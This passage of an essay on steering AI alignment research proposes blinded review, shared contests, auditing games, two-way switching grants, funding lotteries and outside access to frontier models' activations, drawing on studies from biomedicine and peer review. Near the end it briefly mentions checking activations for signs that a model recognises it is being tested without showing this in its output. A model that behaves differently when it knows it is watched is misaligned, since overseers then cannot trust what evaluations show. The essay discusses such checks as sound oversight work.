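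It is harder to hold people to a promise to change their minds. Supporters of two leading theories of consciousness agreed on predictions before a joint experiment, whose results the Cogitate Consortium published in 2025. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither camp abandoned its theory. The researcher might do better to share her written commitment with a colleague from the other programme, who will remember it.

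Hiding authors' names from reviewers can reduce the influence of prestige. Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers a finance paper coauthored by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior researcher's name. Someone could test Hendrycks's claim about deference to Olah by asking alignment researchers to judge an unfamiliar interpretability result with or without Anthropic's name on it.

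Blinding is more useful with shared tasks, because people compare methods on the same problem. Biologists have run a contest of this kind, CASP, since 1994. Teams predict protein shapes that experimenters have worked out but not yet published, and assessors score the predictions without knowing who made them. When Google DeepMind's AlphaFold won by a wide margin in 2020, biologists accepted the result quickly, though the company had entered the field only a few years before.

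An auditing game could serve the same purpose in alignment. Each programme could design half of the targets so that the selection favours neither, and the scorers could judge the auditors' guesses without knowing which tools the auditors used. Even then, researchers lack the kind of verified answers about a real model's aims that biologists have about proteins, so a contest would not settle which programme will matter more later.

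Money can make switching easier, but Myers's estimates suggest that it takes a lot of money to get established scientists to change topics even slightly. Funding people and letting them choose their topics may be more efficient. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) studied biomedical scientists funded this way by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives them several years and tolerates early failure. These scientists produced many more highly cited papers than similar scientists with ordinary NIH grants, and they explored more new topics. The institute picks exceptional people, so selection may explain some of the difference despite careful matching.

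A switching grant in alignment could pay a researcher's salary for a year while she learns the other programme, without requiring her to stay in it. The grant should be available in both directions. A grant that only helped people leave interpretability for evaluation would make switching easier but add the funder's preference to the other influences on their choice.

Partly random funding would directly reduce the effect of that preference. A funder would reject the weak proposals, fund the few outstanding ones, and hold a lottery among the rest, which reviewers often can't rank reliably. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 NIH applications, all of which had eventually won funding, and found that two reviewers of the same application agreed no more than two reviewers of different applications. In the example of the ten researchers, a lottery would replace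 the single coin flip with several separate ones.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for some of its riskier grants since 2013. In a survey of applicants by Liu and colleagues (2020), 63% approved of the lottery for those grants and 25% did not. That suggests researchers will tolerate a lottery, but there is little evidence on whether it leads to better research. A lottery would still be worth trying in alignment because it would let a funder measure the effect of funding. Winners and losers would differ only by chance, so the funder could compare how many of each were still working on their proposed topic three years later. Existing records of alignment grants don't allow such a clean comparison.

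Shared access to models affects what people can study. Fiona Murray and colleagues (2016) examined a case that resembles the release of a closed model. Until the late 1990s, DuPont placed strict conditions on scientists who wanted to use certain genetically engineered mice. The NIH then negotiated easier terms for academics. After that, research on these mice drew in more new scientists and branched out in more new directions than research on other engineered mice. The terms changed for reasons unrelated to any one scientist's plans, so this is better evidence than comparing researchers who have access with those who don't.

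A frontier lab could run approved experiments on its models' activations without releasing the weights, much as NDIF does with open-weight models. Outside academics could then test white-box methods on the systems people worry about, and independent evaluators could check the activations for signs of test recognition that don't appear in a model's output. But if the lab chose the experiments, outsiders would have a strong reason to propose whatever its staff already liked. An outside panel could instead screen the proposals for security and merit, then draw lots among the good ones when there isn't enough computing time for them all.
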